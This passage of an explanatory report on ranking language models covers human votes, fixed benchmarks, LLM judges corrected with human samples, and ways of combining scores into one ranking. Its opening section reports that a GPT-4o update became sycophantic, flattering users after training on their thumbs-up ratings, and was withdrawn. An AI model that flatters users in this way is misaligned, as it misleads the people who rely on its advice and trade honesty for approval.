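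Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style, but didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good results from tests and users. It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was not fully independent of the update's training, because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A vote on an answer can't record the regret a person may feel a month after enjoying flattering advice.

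Votes and tests cannot always be relied on to correct each other. In this case only the expert testers gave a warning. Votes and tests both favoured the update, so any weighted average of the two would have favoured it too, and there was no disagreement between them to prompt a closer look.

This episode doesn't show that expert impressions are generally more reliable, because OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. It also lacks a proper outcome measure, since the company hasn't reported how many people acted on bad advice. OpenAI withdrew the update after two days of watching early use and internal signals, including user feedback. This later feedback from more users helped reveal a problem that the earlier A/B test had missed.

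OpenAI responded partly by adding a fixed test for sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations. It also committed to blocking a launch over concerns about behaviour even when A/B results look good.

### How far the cases support using both

| Case | Models | User approval measured | Fixed tests measured | What happened to the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues | 7, in 4 groups | Yes | Yes | Time saved matched tests better than approval, except at the top |
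| Chang and colleagues | 2 | No | Yes | Same order, much smaller gap |
| Bean and colleagues | 3 | No | Yes | Changed, but within the noise |
| METR (2026) | 5 | No | Yes | Same leader, but GPT-5 fell |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | 2 versions | Yes | Yes | Both favoured the version that OpenAI withdrew |

Most of these cases show that fixed tests miss something important. This supports adding another measure, but not votes in particular, because three of the five didn't collect any. Votes might have missed the same things. Bean and colleagues' participants couldn't tell which of a chatbot's suggestions were correct, so they would probably have struggled to vote for the more accurate of two chatbots. Only one study has votes or similar signals, test results and outcomes for several models. Its results slightly favour the tests, but it is small and old.

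The cases better support checking any ranking against results in use before relying on it for an important decision. They also suggest that an evaluator should let people phrase their own requests, include a group that doesn't use the models, and have someone qualified examine the result.

Showing in general whether votes or tests rank models better would take a much larger study. If tests correlated with outcomes at 0.8 and votes at 0.5, researchers would need nearly 30 models to have even an even chance of detecting the difference. (This treats the two correlations as independent. If votes and tests agree with each other, somewhat fewer models would do.)

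Evaluators can reduce the work by comparing only models that votes and tests rank in opposite orders, as happened with Llama 4 Maverick and some of its rivals. They would assign two such models to users at random. If 60% of people succeed with one model and 50% with the other, about 390 people per model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One trial is enough to choose between those two models, but researchers would have to repeat it with many pairs to learn which measure is usually right. If the model with the higher test scores did better in 15 of 20 pairs, that would be fairly good evidence for trusting the tests on that kind of work.

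## Using automatic scores to stretch a budget of human judgements

Trials with real users are too slow for most comparisons, so evaluators still depend heavily on votes. But recruited voters cost money, and telling two similar models apart takes thousands of votes. Evaluators can reduce that number with prediction-powered inference. An LLM judge scores all the answers, people vote on a random sample of them, and evaluators use those votes to correct the judge's scores for the full set.

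### How many votes a close comparison needs

Suppose voters prefer model A to model B 52% of the time. With 2,400 votes, the margin of error is two percentage points, which isn't enough to detect A's lead reliably. About half the time, A's observed share will fall below 52% by chance, and its lead will be too small to distinguish from a tie.

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, while keeping the risk of a false alarm at 5%. If p is the true win rate, the number of decided votes they need is about

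n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)²

Here 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detection, and 0.25 is the variance of a single vote between evenly matched models.

| True win rate | Lead in Arena points | Votes needed | Cost at $2 a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 | $39,200 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 | $9,800 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 | $1,570 |
| 60% | 70 | 200 | $390 |

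The gap between first and tenth place on Arena's text board in September 2026 corresponded to a win rate of about 52%. A company that pays its voters would need nearly $10,000 to confirm that one model leads another by that much.

### Correcting a judge with a sample of votes

Suppose an LLM judge compares A's and B's answers to 5,000 prompts and picks A on 58% of them. People then vote on 500 of those prompts, chosen at random, and pick A on 51%. The judge picked A on 57% of the same 500 prompts, 6 points more than people did. Subtracting this error from the judge's overall result gives 58 − 6 = 52%.

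The general formula is

estimate = H + w × (J_all − J_sample)

where H is the average human result on the L prompts that people judged, J_sample is the judge's average on those same prompts, and J_all is its average on all N prompts. The weight w determines how much the judge's scores count. With w = 1 the formula gives 51 + (58 − 57) = 52%, as before. With w = 0 it ignores the judge.

This estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, however bad the judge is. Because people judged a random sample of the prompts, J_sample and J_all are equal on average, so the term in brackets averages zero. The formula therefore estimates the same quantity as H, and the judge's scores only correct for chance differences between the sample and the full set. In the example, the judge's results suggest that the sampled prompts were slightly less favorable to A than the full set.

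The weight matters because full subtraction can make the estimate less precise than human judgements alone. Let r be the correlation, across prompts, between the human result and the automatic one. If both have the same variance and there are many automatic scores, full subtraction multiplies the variance of the estimate by 2(1 − r). With r = 0.35 the multiplier is 1.3, so the evaluator would have done better to ignore the judge. The best weight is the slope of a line that predicts human results from automatic ones, which equals r when both have the same variance. In the example, a weight of 0.35 would give an estimate of 51.35%.

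With the best weight, the variance follows in a few steps:

1. Split each human result into the part the line predicts from the automatic score and a remainder. If s² is the variance of the human results, the predicted part has variance r²s² and the remainder has variance (1 − r²)s².
2. The judge has scored all N prompts, so the average of the predicted part has variance r²s²/N.
3. Only L prompts have human results, so the average of the remainder has variance (1 − r²)s²/L.
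4. The two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

variance = s² × [(1 − r²)/L + r²/N]

Human votes alone would give a variance of s²/L. When N is much larger than L, the second term almost disappears and the variance falls by a proportion of about r². The same precision then takes about 36% fewer human judgements if r is 0.6, and 9% fewer if r is 0.3. If the judge has scored only the prompts that people also judged, N equals L and the automatic scores don't reduce the number of human judgements needed.

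The same formula works for ratings. The human result for each prompt is then A's rating minus B's, and the automatic result is A's automatic score minus B's. The two scales don't have to match, because the weight converts one to the other.

Statisticians call this technique control variates. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) applied it to systems that write summaries and answer questions. The paper also proved that no other unbiased method using the same automatic score has a lower worst-case variance. Prediction-powered inference, a more general framework from 2023, amounts to the same technique when the goal is to estimate an average.

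### The scores must be for the same answers

The correction works only because people and the judge assess the same answers. Suppose an evaluator has human votes on 500 chat prompts and MMLU scores for models A and B. The MMLU scores may show that A knows more than B, but nobody voted on the MMLU answers, so the evaluator can't measure how far the test results differ from human preferences. Using MMLU to adjust the vote result would require assuming that a gap on one set of questions carries over to another. That assumption may be reasonable, but the adjusted result isn't guaranteed to be unbiased.

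To use an automatic score in the formula, an evaluator has to apply it to the models' answers to the voters' own prompts. Running a fixed benchmark is cheap but doesn't produce those scores. The roughly 20 hours of chip time that Desai and colleagues used per model would cost $40 to $60 if a high-end chip rents for $2 to $3 an hour.

The sample also has to be random. If people vote only on short answers because those are quicker to read, the evaluator measures the judge's error on short answers and may wrongly apply it to long ones. The judge's version and instructions should also stay fixed throughout, because changing them could change its error.

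If an evaluator trains or adjusts the judge on the same votes used to correct it, the judge may match those votes unusually well, which makes its error look smaller than it is on the other prompts. Using separate votes for training and correction avoids this.

The correction also doesn't fix problems with the votes. If the voters are mostly young, or prefer long answers for bad reasons, the estimate will reflect how these voters would have voted on all 5,000 prompts.

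### Splitting a budget

Suppose an evaluator has $1,000, a human judgement costs $2, an automatic score costs one cent, and r is 0.6. Spending everything on people buys 500 judgements. The split that minimises the variance has

N/L = r/√(1 − r²) × √(human price / automatic price)

With these numbers, that is 0.75 × √200, or about 10.6 automatic scores for each human judgement. The budget then pays for about 475 human judgements ($950) and 5,000 automatic scores ($50). The bracket in the variance formula becomes 0.64/475 + 0.36/5,000 = 0.00142, the same as for 705 human judgements alone, which is 205 more than the original 500.

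The exact split matters little. With 450 human judgements and 10,000 automatic scores, the result is still worth about 686 human judgements. The correlation and the prices matter much more:

| Human price | Automatic price | r | Best split of $1,000 (human / automatic) | Worth, in human judgements | Human judgements alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0.01 | 0.6 | 475 / 5,000 | 705 | 500 |
| $2 | $0.01 | 0.35 | 487 / 2,570 | 541 | 500 |
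| $2 | $0.20 | 0.6 | 404 / 960 | 510 | 500 |
| $25 | $0.01 | 0.6 | 39 / 1,480 | 61 | 40 |

If an automatic score costs 20 cents, using it gains almost nothing even when its correlation with human judgements is 0.6, and below about 0.57 the evaluator should spend the whole budget on human judgements. If the score costs one cent, it is worth using at any correlation above 0.14.

Even in the best of these cases, the evaluator can detect only slightly smaller differences between models. With 500 votes, there is an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 56.3%. With the equivalent of 705 votes, there is the same chance of detecting a win rate of 55.3%, but a win rate of 52% is still far too small to detect reliably.

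Real prices vary widely with the task. In 2018, Chaganty and colleagues paid about $0.15 to have a short summary rated and $0.40 to have an answer checked for correctness. MixEval's cost estimate assumed five cents a vote, while HUMAINE paid about £2.25 for a comparison that included a conversation. Experts cost more. If a specialist charges $100 an hour and takes 15 minutes to check an answer, each judgement costs $25, as in the table's last row.

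Expert judgements are limited by access to the experts as well as by money. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts evaluate models on European executives' decisions, notes that a new group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Adding newer models also becomes harder over time, as the organisation loses access to the original experts. An organisation that expects to test later models should therefore save some of the experts' time for those models.

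Automatic scores aren't always cheap either. *JudgeLM* (2023) used 100,000 GPT-4 judgements, which cost about $4,000, or four cents each. Models of the same ability are cheaper now, but evaluators often want the newest model as the judge, and a judge that reasons at length costs more per verdict. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what LLM judges need to be shown, used three commercial judges and dropped a fourth, Claude Sonnet 5, because of its cost.

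### How much researchers have saved

The r = 0.6 in the budget example is optimistic. Chaganty and colleagues collected about 10,000 human judgements of summaries and answers, and tested automatic metrics that compare a system's text with a reference text. The correction saved only 7% to 13% of the cost of human evaluation.

Those metrics were much cruder than today's LLM judges. In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) applied the same correction to win rates, using early Arena votes on 20 models and MT-Bench votes on six. Their judges were GPT-4 and several small reward models. They calculated r² for each pair of models with at least 100 votes, then averaged the results.

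| Judge | Saving on Arena votes | Saving on MT-Bench votes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM-2B, trained further on votes | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, trained further on votes | 24.8% | 12.6% |

Zhou and colleagues put the saving at 10% to 20%. When they repeatedly drew random samples of votes, the actual errors shrank almost exactly as r² predicted. Using GPT-4 without correction gave much larger errors.

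The further training is promising because it tripled Skywork's saving on Arena. The researchers tested each model with a judge trained only on votes between the other models, so the gain should carry over to new models of a similar kind. The saving may shrink for models that write very differently from any in the training data, though the estimate would stay unbiased. This approach is most useful to an organisation with thousands of old votes and many future models to test.

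Confirming a 52% win rate takes 4,900 votes. A saving of 12.2% would reduce that to about 4,300, and a saving of 24.8% would reduce it to about 3,700. At $2 a vote, this would save about $1,200 or $2,400 respectively, before paying for the automatic scores.

The savings are similar in translation, even though it has some of the best-developed automatic metrics. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the method on six datasets from WMT, an annual translation competition. Each dataset has human ratings for 11 to 17 systems on more than a thousand passages, so the researchers could hide most of the ratings and check their estimates against the full set. On the five datasets from 2022 and 2023, the best metric would have saved 9% to 19% of the human ratings. On the English–German data, BLEU, an old metric that counts matching word sequences, would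 have saved 1.3%.

Gao and colleagues also show how misleading an uncorrected judge can be. When they relied only on GEMBA, which uses an LLM to score translations, their 95% confidence intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, because the large number of automatic scores gave a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. After correction with human ratings, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals based on human ratings alone.

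### Why the savings are small

An automatic metric can rank models well and still save few human ratings, because the saving depends on how well it scores individual answers. On the English–Chinese translation data, the systems' average scores on chrF, a metric that counts matching letter sequences, correlated at 0.945 with their average human ratings. That is excellent by the standards of most agreement studies, yet chrF would have saved only 3.7% of the human ratings. Averaging over a thousand passages cancels out most of a metric's mistakes on single passages, but the correction saves ratings only to the extent that the metric predicts which passages one system translates better than the other.

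The difference in quality between two systems is also harder to predict than the quality of one. Averaged over all metrics and pairs of systems, the correlation with human ratings across Gao and colleagues' datasets ranged from 0.27 to 0.43 for a single system's translations, but only from 0.17 to 0.25 for the differences between two systems. A metric may easily detect that a passage is hard for all systems, but this doesn't help to compare two of them.

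A judge's rate of agreement with voters, a, can mislead in the same way. If two models are evenly matched and the judge favours neither, r = 2a − 1, so a judge that agrees with voters 80% of the time has r = 0.6, and one that agrees 67% of the time has r = 0.34. But if A beats B in 90% of votes, a judge that always picks A will agree with 90% of votes and still not reduce the number of human votes needed, because its verdict is the same for every prompt. Agreement rates pooled over many pairs of models include many such lopsided pairs, so they probably make judges look more useful than they are for close ones.

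Noise in the human judgements limits the saving too. Two people often disagree about the same answer, and no automatic score can predict which of them the evaluator will happen to ask. If g is the variance from such disagreement divided by the variance in the answers' average human ratings, then even a perfect judge has

r² = 1/(1 + g)

When Chaganty and colleagues asked people to rate the overall quality of summaries from 1 to 3, g was 1.00, so a perfect metric would have saved at most half the ratings. When they instead asked people to edit each summary until it was good, and measured how much they changed, g fell to 0.36, which raised the maximum saving to about 74%.

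Clearer questions can therefore make automatic scores more useful, but they may cost more. Editing cost $0.40 per summary instead of $0.15. If the gap between the systems is the same relative to the spread in quality, the lower noise reduces the number of judgements needed by about a third, which doesn't make up for a price more than twice as high. Asking for a written reason or a highlighted error might reduce noise more cheaply. Chaganty and colleagues found that making people highlight the text that supported their decision improved the quality of answer checks without raising the cost.

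An evaluator can estimate r before committing the budget by collecting a pilot sample of votes and automatic scores on the same answers. With 200 votes and a true correlation of 0.35, the estimate will usually fall between about 0.23 and 0.47, corresponding to savings of 5% to 22%. This estimate is rough but precise enough to rule out a useless judge. If the pilot prompts are a random sample, the pilot votes also count towards the final result.

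### When the model is better than the judge

The models that people most want to compare are new, and may be better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the judge is no better at a task than the model it is judging, an unbiased correction can at most double the effective number of human judgements, however many automatic scores there are. This means that automatic scores can reduce the number of human judgements needed by at most half.

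To see why, suppose the model and the judge each answer 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. The judge marks the model wrong whenever their answers differ. The model makes 100 mistakes, and the judge catches 90 of them. But the judge also marks 90 of the model's 900 correct answers wrong, because it got those questions wrong itself. So half of the answers it marks wrong are actually correct. Here r² is about 0.39, so 100 human labels combined with the judge's scores give as precise an estimate as 164 human labels alone. If both were right 99% of the time, r² would be about 0.49, just under the limit.

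Without any correction, the judge may rank the models backwards. This happens on yes-or-no questions if every model gets a question right whenever the judge does, and the models differ only in how many of the judge's mistakes they avoid. Each mistake a model avoids counts as a disagreement with the judge, so the best model gets the lowest score. In a more realistic test, Dorner and colleagues used answers from Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of MMLU questions, to score ten leading models of July 2024. The resulting ranking was very different from the true one.

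A high agreement rate doesn't rule out a large bias. A judge that agrees with the correct verdict 90% of the time may overstate or understate a model's score by up to 10 points. If it overstates one model's score and understates another's, it can rank the two in the wrong order even when their true scores are almost 20 points apart.

In their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, savings of more than half were rare, and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. Judges and the models they judge have both improved since 2024, but the proof doesn't depend on how good either is in absolute terms. Evaluators may be able to avoid the limit by giving the judge information that the models lacked, such as an expert's reference answer or the result of running the code, since a judge with an answer key can be much better at marking a question than at answering it.

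### Choosing what people should judge

If a judge is more reliable on some prompts than others, people's time is better spent where it is weak. An LLM judge may be good at checking the capital of France but poor at deciding whether advice on cooking a hamburger is acceptable. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, use this example to introduce a method that works as follows:

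1. Before collecting any judgements, divide the prompts into groups, such as factual and open-ended questions.
2. Draw a random sample from each group for people to judge.
3. Correct the judge separately in each group, with its own weight.
4. Average the results according to each group's share of all prompts.

Suppose half the prompts are factual, with r = 0.8, and half are open-ended, with r = 0.2. Everything else about the two groups is the same, and automatic scores are almost free. With 500 human judgements, the options compare like this:

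| Method | Factual / open-ended judgements | Worth, in human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic scores | 250 / 250 | 500 |
| One weight for all prompts | 250 / 250 | 667 |
| Separate weights | 250 / 250 | 758 |
| Separate weights, more people where the judge is weak | 190 / 310 | 801 |

In the last row, each group receives human judgements in proportion to both its size and the standard deviation of the part of those judgements that the judge fails to predict. The evaluator has to estimate this standard deviation, for example from a pilot sample. Fisch and colleagues prove that, when estimating averages from large samples, their method is at least as precise as the ordinary correction, even if the evaluator allocates human judgements in proportion to group size alone. The gain is small if the judge is about equally reliable in every group.

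Many small groups would create a different problem, because each weight needs a reasonable number of judgements to estimate. Gao and colleagues simulated comparisons between two equally good systems, with only 20 human judgements in each. The standard significance test should have found a false difference 5% of the time, but after the correction it did so up to 12.3% of the time. A permutation test kept the rate close to 5%. This test randomly flips the sign of each prompt's difference many times and checks how often the result is as extreme as the observed one. It is safer when there are fewer than about 100 human judgements.

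Evaluators can often save more by having people judge both models on the same prompts, which requires no automatic scores. Some prompts are hard for every model, and comparing answers to the same prompt removes that variation. In Gao and colleagues' data, using different passages for the two systems raised the variance of human-only comparisons by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset. Using the same passages therefore saved roughly 14% to 64% of the human ratings. On four of the five datasets from 2022 and 2023, that was more than the best automatic metric saved. Head-to-head votes already use the same prompt for both models, but evaluators who collect separate ratings can easily lose this advantage.

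One opinion on each of 500 prompts is also usually better than two opinions on each of 250. Second opinions reduce only the noise from disagreement between people, whereas new prompts also reduce the noise from the choice of prompts. A few repeated judgements are still useful for measuring how much people disagree.

### Relying more heavily on the judge

Some methods promise larger savings. One is to correct a judge using its error rates. Suppose a judge picks A in 80% of the cases where people prefer A, and in 30% of the cases where they prefer B. If it picks A on 62% of all prompts, the true win rate is

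(0.62 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 64%

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such error rates into its estimates. If the rates come from a random sample of votes on the same two models, this approach uses much the same information as prediction-powered inference, so it shouldn't save many more votes. It saves far more if the evaluator reuses error rates from earlier models, since the new models may then need no votes. But the result is biased if the judge's error rates are different for the new models. In the example, if the judge picks A in 40% of the cases where people prefer B, instead of 30%, the true win rate is 55%.

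Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023) report in *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation* that they needed only about half the usual number of human ratings. They first compared chat, summarising and translation systems using automatic metrics alone, and only about half of the verdicts on pairs of systems matched those from human ratings. In about 30% of pairs, the metric scores differed significantly but the human ratings did not. In 10% to 20%, the wrong system scored higher on the metric.

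Their method estimates the metric's error rates from human ratings and allows for the uncertainty in those estimates. It collects the ratings in batches and stops asking about a pair of systems once one is clearly better. The final verdicts matched those from the full set of human ratings in 95% of cases. Much of the saving probably came from stopping early, since a 70% to 30% contest needs fewer votes than a close one. Stopping early also works without a metric. But checking the results after every batch makes it more likely that a system will be declared better by chance, so evaluators should use a stopping rule designed for repeated checks.

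An evaluator with very few human votes might do better to rely entirely on a biased automatic judge instead. Wei and Jia made this argument for automatic metrics in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021). Human ratings are right on average but noisy in small numbers, while a metric applied to thousands of answers is consistent but biased. The metric's estimate is closer to the truth, on average, when its bias is smaller than the standard error of the human result.

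With L votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of the win rate is 50/√L percentage points. A judge that is off by 3 points is therefore more accurate than the votes alone when there are fewer than about 280 of them, and a judge that is off by 8 points only when there are fewer than about 40. Combining the votes with the judge's scores lowers the 280-vote threshold slightly, to about 240 if the correlation r between votes and scores is 0.35.

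An evaluator who relies on the judge alone has to know the size of its bias. With 100 votes and r = 0.35, the margin of error on that bias is about 11 points, too wide to distinguish a bias of 3 points from one of 8. Past results with similar models may help, but a judge's bias can change from one model to the next. Trusting the judge alone is reasonable for quick decisions during development, such as which of ten versions to test further. Before publishing a ranking or choosing a supplier, an evaluator should pay for enough votes to correct for the judge's bias.

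## Putting votes and tests into one ranking

Even after careful correction, a vote score measures only what people prefer. To produce one ranking that also counts test results, an evaluator has to build a composite score by putting both measures on the same scale, giving each a weight, and adding them up. The choices made at each step can change which model ranks first.

### How the steps pick a winner

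Suppose models A, B and C have these scores:

| Model | Vote score | Test score | Votes, rescaled | Test, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 1490 | 70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| C | 1470 | 75 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The rescaling sets the lowest score on each measure to 0 and the highest to 1. B's vote score is 20 points above the lowest on a range of 30, so it becomes 0.67. If w is the weight on votes, the composite is

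w × rescaled votes + (1 − w) × rescaled test

| Vote weight | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.30 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | B |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.70 | C |

Any of the three models can win depending on the vote weight, and none of these weights is obviously wrong. The winner can also change if A's vote score shifts within the usual margin of error. With a score of 1495 instead of 1500, A would lose to B at a vote weight of 0.7, by 0.76 to 0.70.

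Adding a weak model, D, with a vote score of 1300 and a test score of 50 changes the ranges of the vote and test scores, but the scores of A, B and C stay the same.

| Model | Votes, rescaled | Test, rescaled | Composite at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| C | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.925 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With equal weights, C now ranks first instead of B. Adding D widened the range of vote scores from 30 points to 200, but the range of test scores only from 15 to 25. As a result, one test point now counts for as much as eight vote points, up from two.

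This exchange rate determines the winner. A wins if a test point is worth less than one vote point, B if it is worth between one and four, and C if it is worth more than four. "Equal weights" can produce a rate in any of these ranges, depending on which models are in the list. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, another common way to rescale, has the same problem. With equal weights, it also ranks B first among the three models and C first among the four.

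An evaluator can avoid this by rescaling against fixed reference points, such as 1400 and 1550 for votes and 40 and 80 for the test. A test point is then always worth 3.75 vote points, B narrowly beats C, and D makes no difference. The evaluator still has to defend the 3.75, but can ask a buyer whether they would rather have B, which should win about 52.9% of votes against C, or C, which gets five more test questions right in every hundred. That is much easier to answer than whether votes deserve a weight of 0.5.

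Adding the scores also lets a strength on one measure make up for a weakness on the other. At a vote weight of 0.7, A wins despite having the worst test score of the three. If the evaluator instead multiplied the two rescaled scores, with the weights as exponents, A's zero on the test would make its total zero, and B would win. Multiplying makes sense when a very poor result on either measure makes a model useless, but zero should then mark an unacceptable score, not just the lowest in the group.

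### Arrow's theorem

Adding a model that nobody has a reason to choose can change the winner when ranks are averaged, even though using ranks instead of scores seems to avoid the problem of scales. In the original example, A, B and C tie with an average rank of 2. Suppose model E joins with a vote score of 1495 and a test score of 55, which are both lower than A's. The average ranks become 2 for A, 2.5 for B and C, and 3 for E, so A now wins outright.

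The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no ranking rule can fully escape this kind of trouble. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, state the theorem for benchmarks with at least two criteria and three models. No rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent overall ranking and also meet all of these conditions:

- If every criterion ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
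- The overall order of two models depends only on how the criteria order those two, and not on where other models stand.
- No single criterion always gets its way.

A short example shows the contradiction when the two measures count equally. A beats B on votes and B beats A on the test, so A and B must tie. E beats B on votes and B beats E on the test, so B and E must tie too. A consistent ranking then has A level with E, although A beats E on both measures. Arrow's theorem also covers rules that treat the measures unequally. It shows that the other conditions can hold together only if one measure decides every comparison, as when votes set the order and tests only break ties.

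Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to collections of tests, with each task as a voter. HELM, for example, ranks models by how often each one beats another on a task. In their illustration, three models take nine tasks. The first two models each win 10 of their 18 pairwise comparisons and tie for first place. Then a fourth model joins, which loses to the second model on all nine tasks but beats the first on three. The second model now has 19 wins and the first has 16, although the three original models are in the same order as before on every task. (The paper prints 17 instead of 16, which doesn't affect the result.)

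This happens with real data too. Gordienko and colleagues examined HELM's version of MMLU, which records each model's accuracy, how long it takes and how much it writes. In world history, they ranked 15 models by their average rank on those three measures, then added Llama-2, the least accurate of all. Claude 3 Opus dropped from third place to fifth, behind two models it had outranked before. The researchers found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

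Ranking each pair of models by which one wins on more measures avoids reversals but can produce a circle. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues searched various sets of three measures for such circles and found them in 51 subjects. Because they were looking for failures, this count shows how many subjects can produce a circle, not how often a typical ranking does.

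Their main, more hopeful argument is that Arrow's theorem requires a rule that works for every conceivable set of rankings, while real measures follow patterns. Majority voting gives a consistent order if the models can be lined up, say from fast to accurate, so that each measure has a single best point on the line and ranks models lower the further they are from it. This held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tried, or 41%. It helps less when there are only votes and one test, because two rankings either agree on a pair of models or leave it tied. A third measure, such as a record of completed tasks, would break the ties.

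Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings and discard scores. Zhang and Hardt point out that it doesn't apply to an average of raw scores, because adding a new model can't change the averages of the others. But averages are affected by changes that should be irrelevant. Suppose someone replaced half the answer key of a four-option test with random letters. A model that scored 60% would fall to about 42.5%, and one that scored 75% would fall to about 50%. Their order would stay the same, but the gap between them would halve, so the test would have half as much influence on the average.

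Zhang and Hardt tested 18 existing collections of tasks with changes like these. The more the model rankings differed from task to task within a collection, the more such a change could disturb the overall ranking. They looked for the most damaging changes, so rankings in ordinary use should be more stable than their results suggest. But the same trade-off applies to votes and tests, because combining them is most informative when they disagree, and the combined ranking then also depends most on arbitrary choices.

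An evaluator can still combine votes and tests into one ranking, but should keep the scores, fix the reference points and state how much a gain in votes counts relative to a gain on the tests. Converting the scores to ranks only hides that last choice.

### Predicting votes from tests

If evaluators want only a vote ranking and use tests to predict it, they don't have to decide how much votes should count relative to tests. They can use data to find the test weights that predict the vote ranking most accurately.

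*Chatbot Arena Estimate* (Spangher, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a score of this kind, which a team at Google built to compare models inside the company without waiting for public votes. The team started from earlier work on how similarly 24 benchmarks had ranked 80 models. They picked representatives from each cluster of similar benchmarks, added a few famous benchmarks, and sorted the selection into three groups: factual knowledge, sensitivity to social bias, and problem solving.

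To combine the results, the team describes each model's accuracy on a benchmark as a range of plausible values, which is narrower when the benchmark has more questions. A simulation draws from the ranges in each group to get a range for the group, then draws from the three group ranges to get a final score with a margin of error. The groups count about equally, so about a third of the score comes from questions about bias and another third from the college maths and computer science parts of MMLU, which is an odd weighting for predicting which chatbot people will like.

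The resulting scores correlated with Arena's at 0.92, compared with 0.77 for MMLU. However, Spangher and colleagues had tried several ways of combining the benchmarks and kept the one that correlated best with Arena. Any test tuned to votes looks good when compared with those same votes. The 0.92 therefore measures how well their method fit models whose Arena scores they already knew, rather than its accuracy on new ones.

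The sample was also small. The paper evaluates 14 models, but its p-values are consistent with about nine models for the 0.92 correlation and twelve for the 0.77. With so few models, the 95% intervals are about 0.66 to 0.98 and 0.35 to 0.93, so the estimate may be no better than MMLU. It is more certain that the estimate is cheaper to run, since it uses roughly a tenth as many questions as MMLU.

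It is also hard to tell from a correlation how large the errors are. If the models' Arena scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, predictions that correlate with them at 0.92 have a typical error of 25 × √(1 − 0.92²), or about 10 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±20. At 0.77, the margin is about ±31. Even at 0.92, the predictions couldn't reliably separate first place from tenth on Arena's text board in late November 2026, because the gap was 26 points and the predictions for both models would have errors.

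Arena's AutoEvals, which use reward models trained on past votes to predict new ones, were tested more fairly. Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026, then predicted the scores of more than 40 models that were new after that date. The predicted and actual rankings correlated at more than 0.98. The predictions put two models in the right order over 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart.

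This is much stronger evidence than the Google figure, because the reward model was predicting results for models that weren't in its training data. But it doesn't show that fixed tests can predict votes this well. AutoEvals score new models' answers to real Arena prompts, so they differ from the votes only in using a reward model instead of people as the judge.

### Updating a forecast with votes

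A forecast is most useful in the first days after a release, when votes are few. The evaluator can then combine it with the votes, weighting each by one divided by the square of its margin of error.

Suppose a forecast gives a new model 1480 ± 20 and the early votes give it 1500 ± 15. The weights are 1/400 and 1/225, which make up 36% and 64% of the total. The combined estimate is

0.36 × 1480 + 0.64 × 1500 ≈ 1493

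and its margin of error is 1/√(1/400 + 1/225), or 12 points. On Arena, about 4,000 votes give a margin of ±10, so a forecast with a margin of ±20 is worth about 1,000 votes. That matters when a model has only 1,800, as this one would. Once the votes alone reach ±5, the forecast's share falls to 6% and it moves the estimate by about one point.

These weights depend only on how accurate each source is, so they don't mean the same thing as the similar-looking weights in a composite score. Both sources estimate what voters will prefer, so a model that is often wrong but popular will still get a high score. Someone who cares about correctness for its own sake still has to decide how much it should count relative to voter preference.

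The formula also assumes that the forecast's margin of error is accurate and that its errors are independent of the errors in the votes. An evaluator should get the margin from forecasts of models not used to build the method, because a margin from the original fit will be too small and give the forecast too much weight.

Averaging the two sources is a mistake when they clearly conflict. If the votes in the example had given 1520 ± 15, they would be 40 points from the forecast, well outside the margin of 25 on that gap. The formula would still return 1506 ± 12, a range that contains neither the forecast nor the vote score. It would be better to find out why the two differ. The model may have an unusual style, or its early voters may be unlike later ones.

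### Rankings that mix sources

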